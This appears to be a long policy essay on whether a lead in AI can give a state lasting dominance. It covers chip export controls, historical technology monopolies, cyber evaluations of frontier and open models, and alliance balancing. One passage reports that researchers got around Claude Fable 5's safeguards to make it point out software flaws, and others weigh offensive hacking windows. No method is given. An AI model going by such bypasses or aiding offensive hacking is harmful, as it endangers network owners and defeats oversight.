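If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million. These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but those companies have to divide their chips among several developers and all their customers.

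The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The chip controls leak badly compared with the older cases, but they still leave a very large gap between Chinese and American computing capacity.

### Rare earths, and the price of enforcement

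Japan could answer an embargo only by going to war, but China can restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other machines. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Supplies ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

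Washington then allowed H20 sales to resume. SemiAnalysis reports that Lutnick called this necessary to get China to restart shipments of key materials. In October China announced much broader controls, which also covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. After Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended these controls for a year.

Retaliation also seems to affect how strictly the United States enforces its rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. When officials hesitate to enforce a control, it restricts less than its text implies, even if the technology is advanced.

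Rare earths are a chokepoint too, and the same five questions apply to them. Other countries have ore and know how to refine it, and buyers can build stocks because a magnet bought today will be just as useful in five years. The United States and its allies could probably weaken China's hold on the supply with several years of investment, which would be hard and expensive but much easier than building an EUV machine from scratch. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that most parts of the AI supply chain have some alternative, though governments plan too little for those at risk. China could also threaten the supply of chips from Taiwan, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies.

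### Where chips differ from oil and rubber

People who think this chokepoint will last longer than the earlier ones argue first that the know-how is hard to copy. Researchers began experimenting with EUV lithography in the 1980s, but factories didn't use it for mass production until 2019. Germany could replace Chilean nitrate with a chemical process that a few companies understood, but an EUV machine needs thousands of suppliers. They include makers of mirrors and lasers who have spent decades learning what goes wrong, and a rival couldn't get that experience from stolen drawings.

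Chips also age, unlike oil, so a stockpile of them becomes less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's needs grow at that rate, a stockpile that meets all of them this year would meet 40 percent next year and 16 percent the year after.

But unlike oil, which is used up when burned, a chip can run for years. If all sales to China stopped tomorrow, Chinese data centers would keep working and China would fall behind gradually. Chip controls therefore can't produce the sudden collapse that Japan's leaders feared. They are also less likely to push the target into a desperate war, because its supply wouldn't run out on a particular date.

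A country can also use nearly any amount of compute to run more AI workers, test more ideas or serve more customers, whereas an army with enough fuel gains little from more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that total compute was the real American advantage. The prediction was too optimistic about China, whose models still trailed by months, but the argument about compute doesn't depend on it.

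A country that is behind can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Huawei links 384 of its chips into one system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. China can tolerate energy-inefficient chips because it can build power plants quickly. Its present difficulty is making enough chips.

### Kaplan's evidence on algorithms

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capability, which gives skeptics of chip controls some support. He made the point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which is mainly about how laboratories could limit the pace of AI development. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*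 (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run.

This is a small amount of compute for a large country. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that, 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. Huawei's Horinger data center could do this in 36 days on paper, or in 71 days if its weaker software halved the efficiency. Chip controls can't stop China from training such a model once its developers know how.

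backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply to that post points out that "most" models leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

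Kaplan added that compute might still be the most important resource for AI research. Developers also use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, so the final training run uses only a small part of the total. A leader with more compute can test more ideas and so find better algorithms first. A follower that copies those algorithms can skip much of that work. Kaplan's evidence therefore weakens the claim that chip controls prevent copying, but supports the claim that they slow original research.

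Anthropic supports strict chip controls, which is a reason for some caution about the second half of his statement. The first half is more persuasive because it is inconvenient for that position.

### How many months a cut buys

Suppose a cut divides a follower's compute by *k*. Better methods make each unit of compute *g* times as useful every year, and the follower's reduced supply then grows by a factor of *h* a year, as it would have without the cut. The follower gets back to where it was after

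*D* = 12 × ln *k* / (ln *g* + ln *h*) months.

Amodei guesses that training costs fall fourfold a year, which suggests *g* = 4, although he was also counting cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a tenfold estimate, which serves as a faster case.

| Cut in compute | Methods 4×, compute 2.5× a year | Methods 10×, compute 2.5× a year | Methods 4×, compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
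| Half | 3.6 months | 2.6 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 7.2 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| Nine-tenths | 12 months | 8.6 months | 20 months |

Kaplan's statement matters here because faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay. Controls that also stop the follower's supply from growing have a much larger effect than a one-time cut.

Comparing the United States and China gives a rough check. The United States has 7.2 times as much AI compute by Epoch AI's location figures, which implies a Chinese lag of about 10 months in the first column and 7 in the second. Most measured lags are between three and eight months. Copying probably accounts for some of the difference between the implied and measured lags, and American compute is also spread across several competing companies and many other uses.

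The formula also applies to the H200, which has about the same computing power as an H100 but more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China started the year with about 2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output adds 0.9 million, and smuggling at the 2025 rate adds about 0.5 million, for a total of 3.4 million. The H200s would have raised that to 6.4 million. A complete ban on H200 sales would have cut China's potential compute by almost half, equivalent to about three months in the first two columns. In practice, Washington allowed some sales, and Beijing's limits on purchases helped keep the number down.

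The three-month estimate assumes that methods improve at the same rate regardless of the follower's compute. If research output depends equally on labor and compute, as in Cotra's calculation, halving compute cuts research output by about 30 percent. With *g* starting at 4, the initial delay rises from 3.6 to 4.4 months. The delay then keeps growing, and a model the follower would otherwise have had two years after the cut arrives more than nine months late. The actual delay is probably between these two estimates, because Chinese developers also learn from American work.

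Three months would be a modest delay for a policy that has already provoked retaliation, unless the leader can do something decisive in that time. But this is only the delay before China gets a given model. With half the compute, China could then run only half as many copies of it, which matters much more if AI agents come to do a large share of a country's work.

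## Do technological monopolies still leak?

Chip controls are the latest of many attempts to keep a powerful technology from rivals. Skeptics conclude from the earlier attempts that a state with a monopoly on such a technology usually loses it, and sooner than its leaders expect. *Decisive Economic Advantage* goes further than "usually", claiming that commanding technological leads "have always eroded".

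The lesson that technological monopolies leak doesn't extend to technological leads. A monopoly ends once a second state can do the same thing at all, but the first may keep doing it better or on a larger scale for decades. The lesson also leaves out what a state can do before its monopoly ends, which for AI may matter more than when it ends.

### Britain's machines and mechanics

In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a water-powered machine for spinning cotton. Parliament had made it a crime in 1719 to recruit British craftsmen in several trades for work abroad. In 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and in 1781 it extended the ban to models and plans.

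The German merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann nevertheless opened a mill with copies of Arkwright's machines near Düsseldorf in 1784, 15 years after the patent. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill run by one of Arkwright's partners, sailed for New York in 1789. He rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island, where they began spinning in December 1790. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills about twenty years later and then had power looms built in Massachusetts. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

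The laws failed mainly because one trained person could carry most of the necessary knowledge, and any country with good carpenters, smiths and clockmakers could supply the rest. But Britain still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles around 1850. Its lead in output lasted several times as long as its monopoly on the technique, which had lasted about 15 years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly says that rivals in AI can catch up in technology without catching up in income.

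### Forty-nine months alone with the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own about 49 months later, on August 29, 1949. Official forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that a capable nation could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take up to 20 years. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. It repeated that estimate on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

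Bush and Conant assumed that other physicists could do what theirs had done, and they predicted the Soviet bomb slightly too early. Groves counted on Soviet industry being backward and short of good uranium ore, and his forecast was about 16 years too late. "Sooner than they expect" therefore fairly describes officials who trust in secrecy and scarce materials, but not the scientists.

U.S. officials learned of the Soviet test from weather aircraft that collected radioactive particles on paper filters. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the monopoly was over, and accepted it only after seeing further intelligence.

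Spies helped the Soviet Union a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that without espionage the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. The monopoly would then have lasted six or seven years, still far short of Groves's 20. The stolen design did not save more time because Soviet engineers still had to mine the uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium. They would also have known without spies that a bomb was possible.

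Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI laboratories with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak their key ideas at about the wartime rate, so rival teams would remain close behind. Ord mainly worried that a laboratory counting on its lead to leave time for safety work near the end of development would have very little.

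### Why the monopoly yielded so little

The United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to later government figures. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, reports that until 1948 the military kept none of the bombs assembled, and that it took 39 men more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry them.

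It was also unclear whether a larger stockpile would have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but that the Soviet Union would fight on. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

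During the 49 months when only the United States had the bomb, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and Mao Zedong's armies won most of China. The bomb may have deterred something worse, which is impossible to prove, but it didn't let Washington dictate terms. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, let alone one that would kill millions of civilians.

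In the Baruch Plan of 1946, Washington offered to give up its nuclear monopoly if an international body controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. According to one study that Hatz covers, Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. Moscow also had little reason to make concessions to end a monopoly that its own scientists expected to break within a few years. A government that tried to bargain with a short lead in AI would face the same difficulty, unless its rivals believed the lead would grow.

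### Technologies that rivals were slow to copy

Political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think the old examples are misleading. They argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become far harder to copy since the industrial age because they are so much more complex. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. Much of the knowledge of how to make those components work together isn't written down. Teams of engineers learned it from their own failures, so someone who steals the drawings doesn't get it.

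They compare Germany's response to the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had comparable ships in service within about four years of the *Dreadnought*'s launch in 1906. Computer espionage and global supply chains should have made imitation easier for China, but its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and without the engines its designers wanted.

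The American monopoly on stealth aircraft as a whole lasted even longer, for more than 30 years after the F-117 became operational in 1983. The claim that monopolies "always eroded" is true of stealth, but the United States fought several wars with stealth aircraft before any other country had them in service. Even so, officials had expected the monopoly to last longer. In 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011.

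Nuclear weapons also spread slowly after the first copy. Only nine states have them after eight decades, partly by choice. Germany and Japan could have built bombs but decided not to, under American protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. The states that most wanted a bomb and had the industry to build one did so. The balance of power depends most on how soon the strongest rival catches up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

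### Is an AI model a loom or a jet engine?

Slater had to rebuild the water frame part by part, and Fuchs's information was useless without plutonium. A trained AI model is easier to copy than the water frame because someone who steals its file has the finished product and needs none of the hidden know-how that Gilli and Gilli describe.

Gilli and Gilli's argument could still apply to training the next model, but Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, so they evidently have the engineers for that. The machines that make the most advanced chips and some of the military systems in which a model would have to work are closer equivalents of the jet engine than the models themselves. Software that connects radars, missiles and commanders is complex in the way Gilli and Gilli mean.

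A monopoly on AI is therefore several monopolies that last for different lengths of time. A state could lose its monopoly on a model in half a year and keep its advantage in chips for a decade. The jet engine is a precedent for chips and the loom is a precedent for models, so it is a mistake to cite the jet engine as evidence that American models are safe from imitation, or the loom as evidence that chip controls must fail soon.

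### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent case of a short monopoly on an ability with military uses. After Anthropic released it to selected partners on April 7, AISI tested it on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack later given to Kimi K3. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders.

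A rival soon matched Mythos. On April 30, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That is hardly different from Mythos' 3 of 10, since a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed 2 or fewer times in 38 percent of such tests. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos, with 71.4 percent against 68.6, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

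OpenAI is also an American company, though, so the United States kept its monopoly when Anthropic lost its own. The date that matters for rival states is when a Chinese or freely downloadable model caught up. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made restrictions on such abilities pointless. That was premature, at least on this test. NIST found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June, reached step 11 on average, half as far as Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, only about level with Opus 4.6.

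The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 129 days after Mythos Preview, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. In the company's own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at developing exploits (working attacks), according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September its weights were public. On September 29, 175 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models of similar capability "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and favors restrictions on dangerous models. But they also acknowledge that a free model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, which does not flatter Anthropic.

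Results on longer attacks are weaker. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Epoch AI's finding that open models lag by six to seven months on cyber is also based on GLM-5.3, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back six to seven months from that finding in mid-October gives roughly the date of Mythos Preview's launch, while counting back from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gives a date a month or more before the launch.

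An open model therefore had comparable skill at building exploits within four to six months. As of early December, eight months after the launch, no published result showed an open model matching Mythos Preview on The Last Ones itself.

Even so, followers copied a large part of this jump faster than the usual trend suggested. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If other closed models had needed those seven months to reach its level, and open models another four to seven after that, GLM-5.3's abilities would not have arrived until the spring of 2027. AISI had warned in its study of open models that the typical lag is a poor guide to when others will reproduce such a jump, and in this case it predicted too late a date.

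### Subtracting the conversion time

A monopoly is useful only while the holder can act on it. Let *L* be the time between the leader and its rival gaining a capability, and *C* the time the leader needs to convert the capability into something usable. The leader then has

*W* = *L* − *C*

months in which it can use the capability and the rival doesn't have it. If *W* is negative, the rival has the capability before the leader's version enters service.

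The bomb's conversion time depended on how it was to be used. Against Japan it was 21 days, from the first test to Hiroshima. The bombers and crews were ready, the war was already under way, and two bombs were enough against an enemy close to defeat. Against the Soviet Union, the plan called for 133 bombs. If the stockpile grew evenly from 50 in mid-1948 to 170 in mid-1949, it reached 133 around March 1949, 44 months after the first American test. That left about five months before the first Soviet test, and the Harmon committee didn't expect the planned attack to win the war.

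| Case | Lead *L* | Conversion *C* | Window *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb against Japan | 49 months | Under 1 month | About 48 months |
| Atomic bomb against the Soviet Union, 133 bombs | 49 months | About 44 months | About 5 months |
| AI model with a year of military certification | 3 to 8 months | 12 months | −9 to −4 months |
| The same model on the Pentagon's 30-day target | 3 to 8 months | 1 month | 2 to 7 months |
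| Hacking with a model like Mythos Preview | 4 to 6 months | Days | About 4 to 6 months |

Even with a negative window, the leader fields its model first if the rival takes just as long to certify its own. Meanwhile, the rival can experiment with a model as good as the one it will soon face. It can look for that model's typical mistakes, rehearse against it and change its own defenses. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to study between 1945 and 1949.

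A positive window can also understate the leader's advantage. In 1950 the Soviet Union had about 5 bombs and the United States had 299, and Soviet bombers couldn't reach American cities in large numbers for years afterward. The United States therefore kept its superiority long after it lost its monopoly in 1949. But from then on, an American president could no longer be certain that only the United States would have nuclear weapons in a nuclear war.

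The hacking row should worry skeptics. A lead in hacking takes days to convert into practical use and lasts for months, so almost all of it is usable. Anthropic's partners used their lead for defense and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had similar models. A government could have used the same months to break into other countries' networks.

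For each flaw it found, the leader would have had to choose between reporting it to the software's maker and keeping it for attacks. Rival states run many of the same browsers and operating systems, so reporting a flaw soon protects the rival's computers too, and keeping it secret leaves the leader's own computers exposed. Followers can also use the fixes to build attacks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A follower therefore also needs very little time to turn a good enough model into usable attacks, so the leader's advantage ends almost as soon as the follower has such a model.

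### When a few months would be enough

To gain a lasting advantage from a temporary monopoly, the leader has to achieve its aim before its rival catches up, and the results have to survive afterward. Espionage easily meets both conditions, since an intruder can copy a laboratory's files in days and keep the copies. Hidden access to a rival's networks can also last for a long time if nobody finds it. These may be the most realistic gains from a short monopoly, and they are very valuable, but they fall short of dominance.

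Keeping a rival's AI program shut down is harder than disrupting it once, because the defenders are alert after the first attack. If each successful attack set the rival back three weeks, the leader would need more than 17 a year. A single attack would be enough only if it did damage that took years to repair, for example by destroying machines that are hard to replace, or if the leader's own research was speeding up so much that a few weeks' delay meant the rival could never catch up.

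The leader might also hold a series of short monopolies. By the time other laboratories had matched the first version of Mythos Preview, AISI had tested a newer one. AISI reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If each generation finds weaknesses that the previous one missed, the leader may always have some attack that its rival can't yet foresee, even though it loses each monopoly within months. This argument is stronger than the claim that any one lead will last, but it weakens if software makers fix flaws faster than new models find them.

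The old lesson about technological monopolies still applies to armed forces that need new factories, weapons that need a year of certification and economies that take decades to reorganize. AI models leak much faster than governments can put them to those uses. The lesson doesn't apply to hacking, where a monopoly of a few months is long enough to act. It also doesn't yet apply to the most advanced chips, which resemble the technologies that rivals took decades to copy.

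A leading state that meant to exploit a short window would also have to know when it was closing. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 left radioactive debris in the air, yet three weeks later the CIA still expected the American monopoly to last four more years. The Modern War Institute points out that AI will probably have no equivalent of the paper filters that collected that debris. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 because it wanted customers, but a government laboratory that reached the same level would have every reason to keep quiet. An attacker counting on two more months of advantage might then find the other side prepared.

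## Do states still balance against the strongest?

Even when a leading state keeps a technology to itself for a while, other states can arm themselves or ally against that state. Coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, and many skeptics expect the same to happen to any state that tries to dominate the world with AI. That expectation rests mostly on the history of modern Europe. In many other times and places, balancing failed or never began, so it was not guaranteed even before AI.

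### Power, threat and the size of the lead

Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of balance-of-power theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no government stands above states, so each has to look after its own survival, and a state much stronger than the others could attack any of them. Weaker states therefore "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them". People who cite Waltz often leave out his two conditions, that the weaker states are free to choose and that their coalition is strong enough to deter an attack.

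Stephen Walt doubted that power alone explains whom states oppose. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet Western Europe allied with the United States. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, also points to the First World War. Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of world industrial production, compared with 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the United States then joined the stronger side. Walt concluded that states balance against the most threatening state, and that threat depends on power, distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions.

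A lead in AI could increase three of the four sources of threat in Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory. It adds to a state's overall power and offensive capability, and hacking makes distance matter less. The fourth source, perceived intentions, depends on how the leading state behaves, so two states with the same lead could provoke very different reactions.

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only superpower. Layne forecast in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would make the world multipolar between 2000 and 2010. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), the prevailing belief throughout the 1990s was that unipolarity would not last. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it would last, because above a certain concentration of power, opposing the leader demands so much that no state tries. Geography also helped the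 United States, because any state in Europe or Asia that armed itself to match a distant America would first alarm its own neighbors.

No coalition formed, and Layne admitted in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that his forecast had been wrong. He gave three reasons. Other powers had motives to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had problems at home. It is also harder to balance against an existing hegemon than against a rising one. He kept the theory but conceded that it can't predict how long a new balance will take to form.

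Wohlforth was right about coalitions but less accurate about timing. He expected no state to match the United States for many decades, but China's output rose from about 11 percent of America's in 1999 to about 65 percent today. China closed much of the gap in 27 years, mostly by growing richer and without major allies.

Whether the United States is above Wohlforth's threshold in AI depends on what one counts. By Epoch AI's estimate of where AI chips have ended up, 72 percent are in the United States. If every other country pooled its chips, the coalition would have

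28 ÷ 72 ≈ 0.39

times as much computing power as the United States. But the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world has three times its economic resources and could in principle buy or build far more chips. Some of its allies could also balance without building anything. ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea supply things American AI companies can't do without. Their governments have every reason not to withhold them, since they rely on the United States for defense, but an ally that did so would do more damage than one that trained its own chatbot.

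### Eight older systems, and five centuries at sea

In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues studied eight systems of states outside modern Europe, spread over more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency toward balance. Some systems stayed balanced for long periods, while in others one state conquered or dominated the rest.

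In ancient China, the kingdom of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. They had formed alliances against it before, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals. Qi, the last to fall, stood aside while Qin conquered the other five. In the eastern Mediterranean around 200 BCE, Pergamon, Rhodes and Athens did balance, but against Macedon, the nearby threat. They asked Rome for help, and Rome ended up dominating all of them. In East Asia between 1300 and 1900, China's smaller neighbors mostly accepted its primacy and made little effort to combine against it.

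Allies that use American AI to hold off China could be making the same choice as Rhodes. It may well be the right choice, since China is nearer to several of them, but it strengthens the leader.

Wohlforth and his colleagues trace many of the failures to free riding. Suppose six states each value independence from the leader at $50 billion, joining a joint effort costs each state $10 billion, and each contribution raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A state that joins gains 0.1 × $50 billion = $5 billion from its own contribution, so it does better to stay out and let the others pay. But if all six joined, each would gain 0.6 × $50 billion = $30 billion for its $10 billion. The leader can make this worse by offering one or two states a good deal to stay out, as Qin did.

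The ancient cases may make resistance look harder than it is now. A state with a few hundred nuclear weapons can, without any allies, threaten to destroy a far stronger state's capital within an hour, which Qi could not do to Qin.

Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010) tested the theory on the great powers of the last five centuries, where it should work best. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, they separated the strongest land power in Europe from the leading sea power in the world, such as the Dutch Republic, Britain and later the United States. The great powers often allied against the land power but seldom against the sea power. When the sea power's lead grew, they formed fewer and smaller coalitions against it, and they allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because a land power's army can take its neighbors' territory, while a sea power mostly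 wants markets, and other states profit from trading with it.

A country resembles a sea power as long as it rents its AI models to the world. Its customers gain from its lead, and the better its models are, the more those customers would lose by breaking with it. The decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner describes is more like a vast army on everyone's border, because its owner could disarm any rival. These findings therefore suggest that states are unlikely to balance against today's American lead, but a government visibly trying for dominance would have less reason to expect the same restraint.

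### Nineteen days without Fable

An AI supplier can cut off its customers quickly, as Anthropic did on June 12, 2026. Three days earlier, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On the afternoon of June 12, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

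Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to point out software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders can check whether Kimi finds the flaws. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable came back on July 1, after 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

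The episode is an imperfect test of balancing because the cutoff was short and Washington was reacting to a security report, not bidding for dominance. But every ally saw that a decision in Washington could remove a tool from its hospitals and companies in one evening. If anything short of war provokes balancing, this kind of event should.

Many allied politicians at least spoke as the theory would predict. Nolan (2026) collected their statements in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national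 defense.

### What allied governments put money into

Most of the terms below for what a worried state can do come from Layne's 2006 article. "Bandwagoning", which means joining the stronger side, is an older term. Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that states often do this because they hope to gain by it, not only out of fear.

| Response | What the state does | An example with AI |
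|---|---|---|
| Hard balancing | Builds military power or alliances to stop the leader | A pact to sabotage the leader's AI program |
| Economic prebalancing | Closes the economic and technical gap first, and arms later | China's investment in its own chips |
| Leash-slipping | Builds military strength to act independently, without fearing attack by the leader | A European army that buys European AI |
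| Soft balancing | Uses diplomacy, law and institutions to constrain the leader | European court rulings against data transfers to the US |
| Bandwagoning | Joins the leader, for safety or profit | Joining an American technology alliance |

The European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, published on June 3, nine days before the order, involves the largest sum in the European debate. It aims to bring about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years and to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not settled how to pay for it. Even fully funded, the package would average about $49 billion a year, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned more than $600 billion of capital spending for 2026. Under the proposed rules, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and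 American companies could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, told The Parliament that the package was "very feeble".

The €422 billion predates the cutoff, so it can't be a response to it. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) mentions about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, but governments were already funding these before the June cutoff, so they can't be a response either. Counting projects also gives a small language model for one ministry the same weight as a national data center.

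Some governments had done more than announce targets. Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved parts of their public sector off Microsoft, and France's armed forces ministry had signed a framework agreement with the French AI company Mistral. These changes began before June because of older quarrels, including tariffs and President Trump's demand for Greenland.

In India, public proposals and government policy have differed. Two days after the order, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals there for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use open-source models. The fund would be about 20 times the annual budget of India's existing national AI program, which has about $1.25 billion over five years. But in February India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for chips and AI supply chains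 meant to counter China. Joining was a government decision to bandwagon, while the fund was still only a proposal.

Allies also wanted more access to American models. Even before the cutoff, Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic had at first limited early use of Mythos to American organizations. On June 30 the company said it was working with the government to give more international partners access. A state that asks for an exemption accepts that Washington decides who gets the best models, and it has less reason to help other states that were refused. Britain already has privileged access, and its AI Security Institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A government organizing a coalition against the United States could not expect that kind of access.

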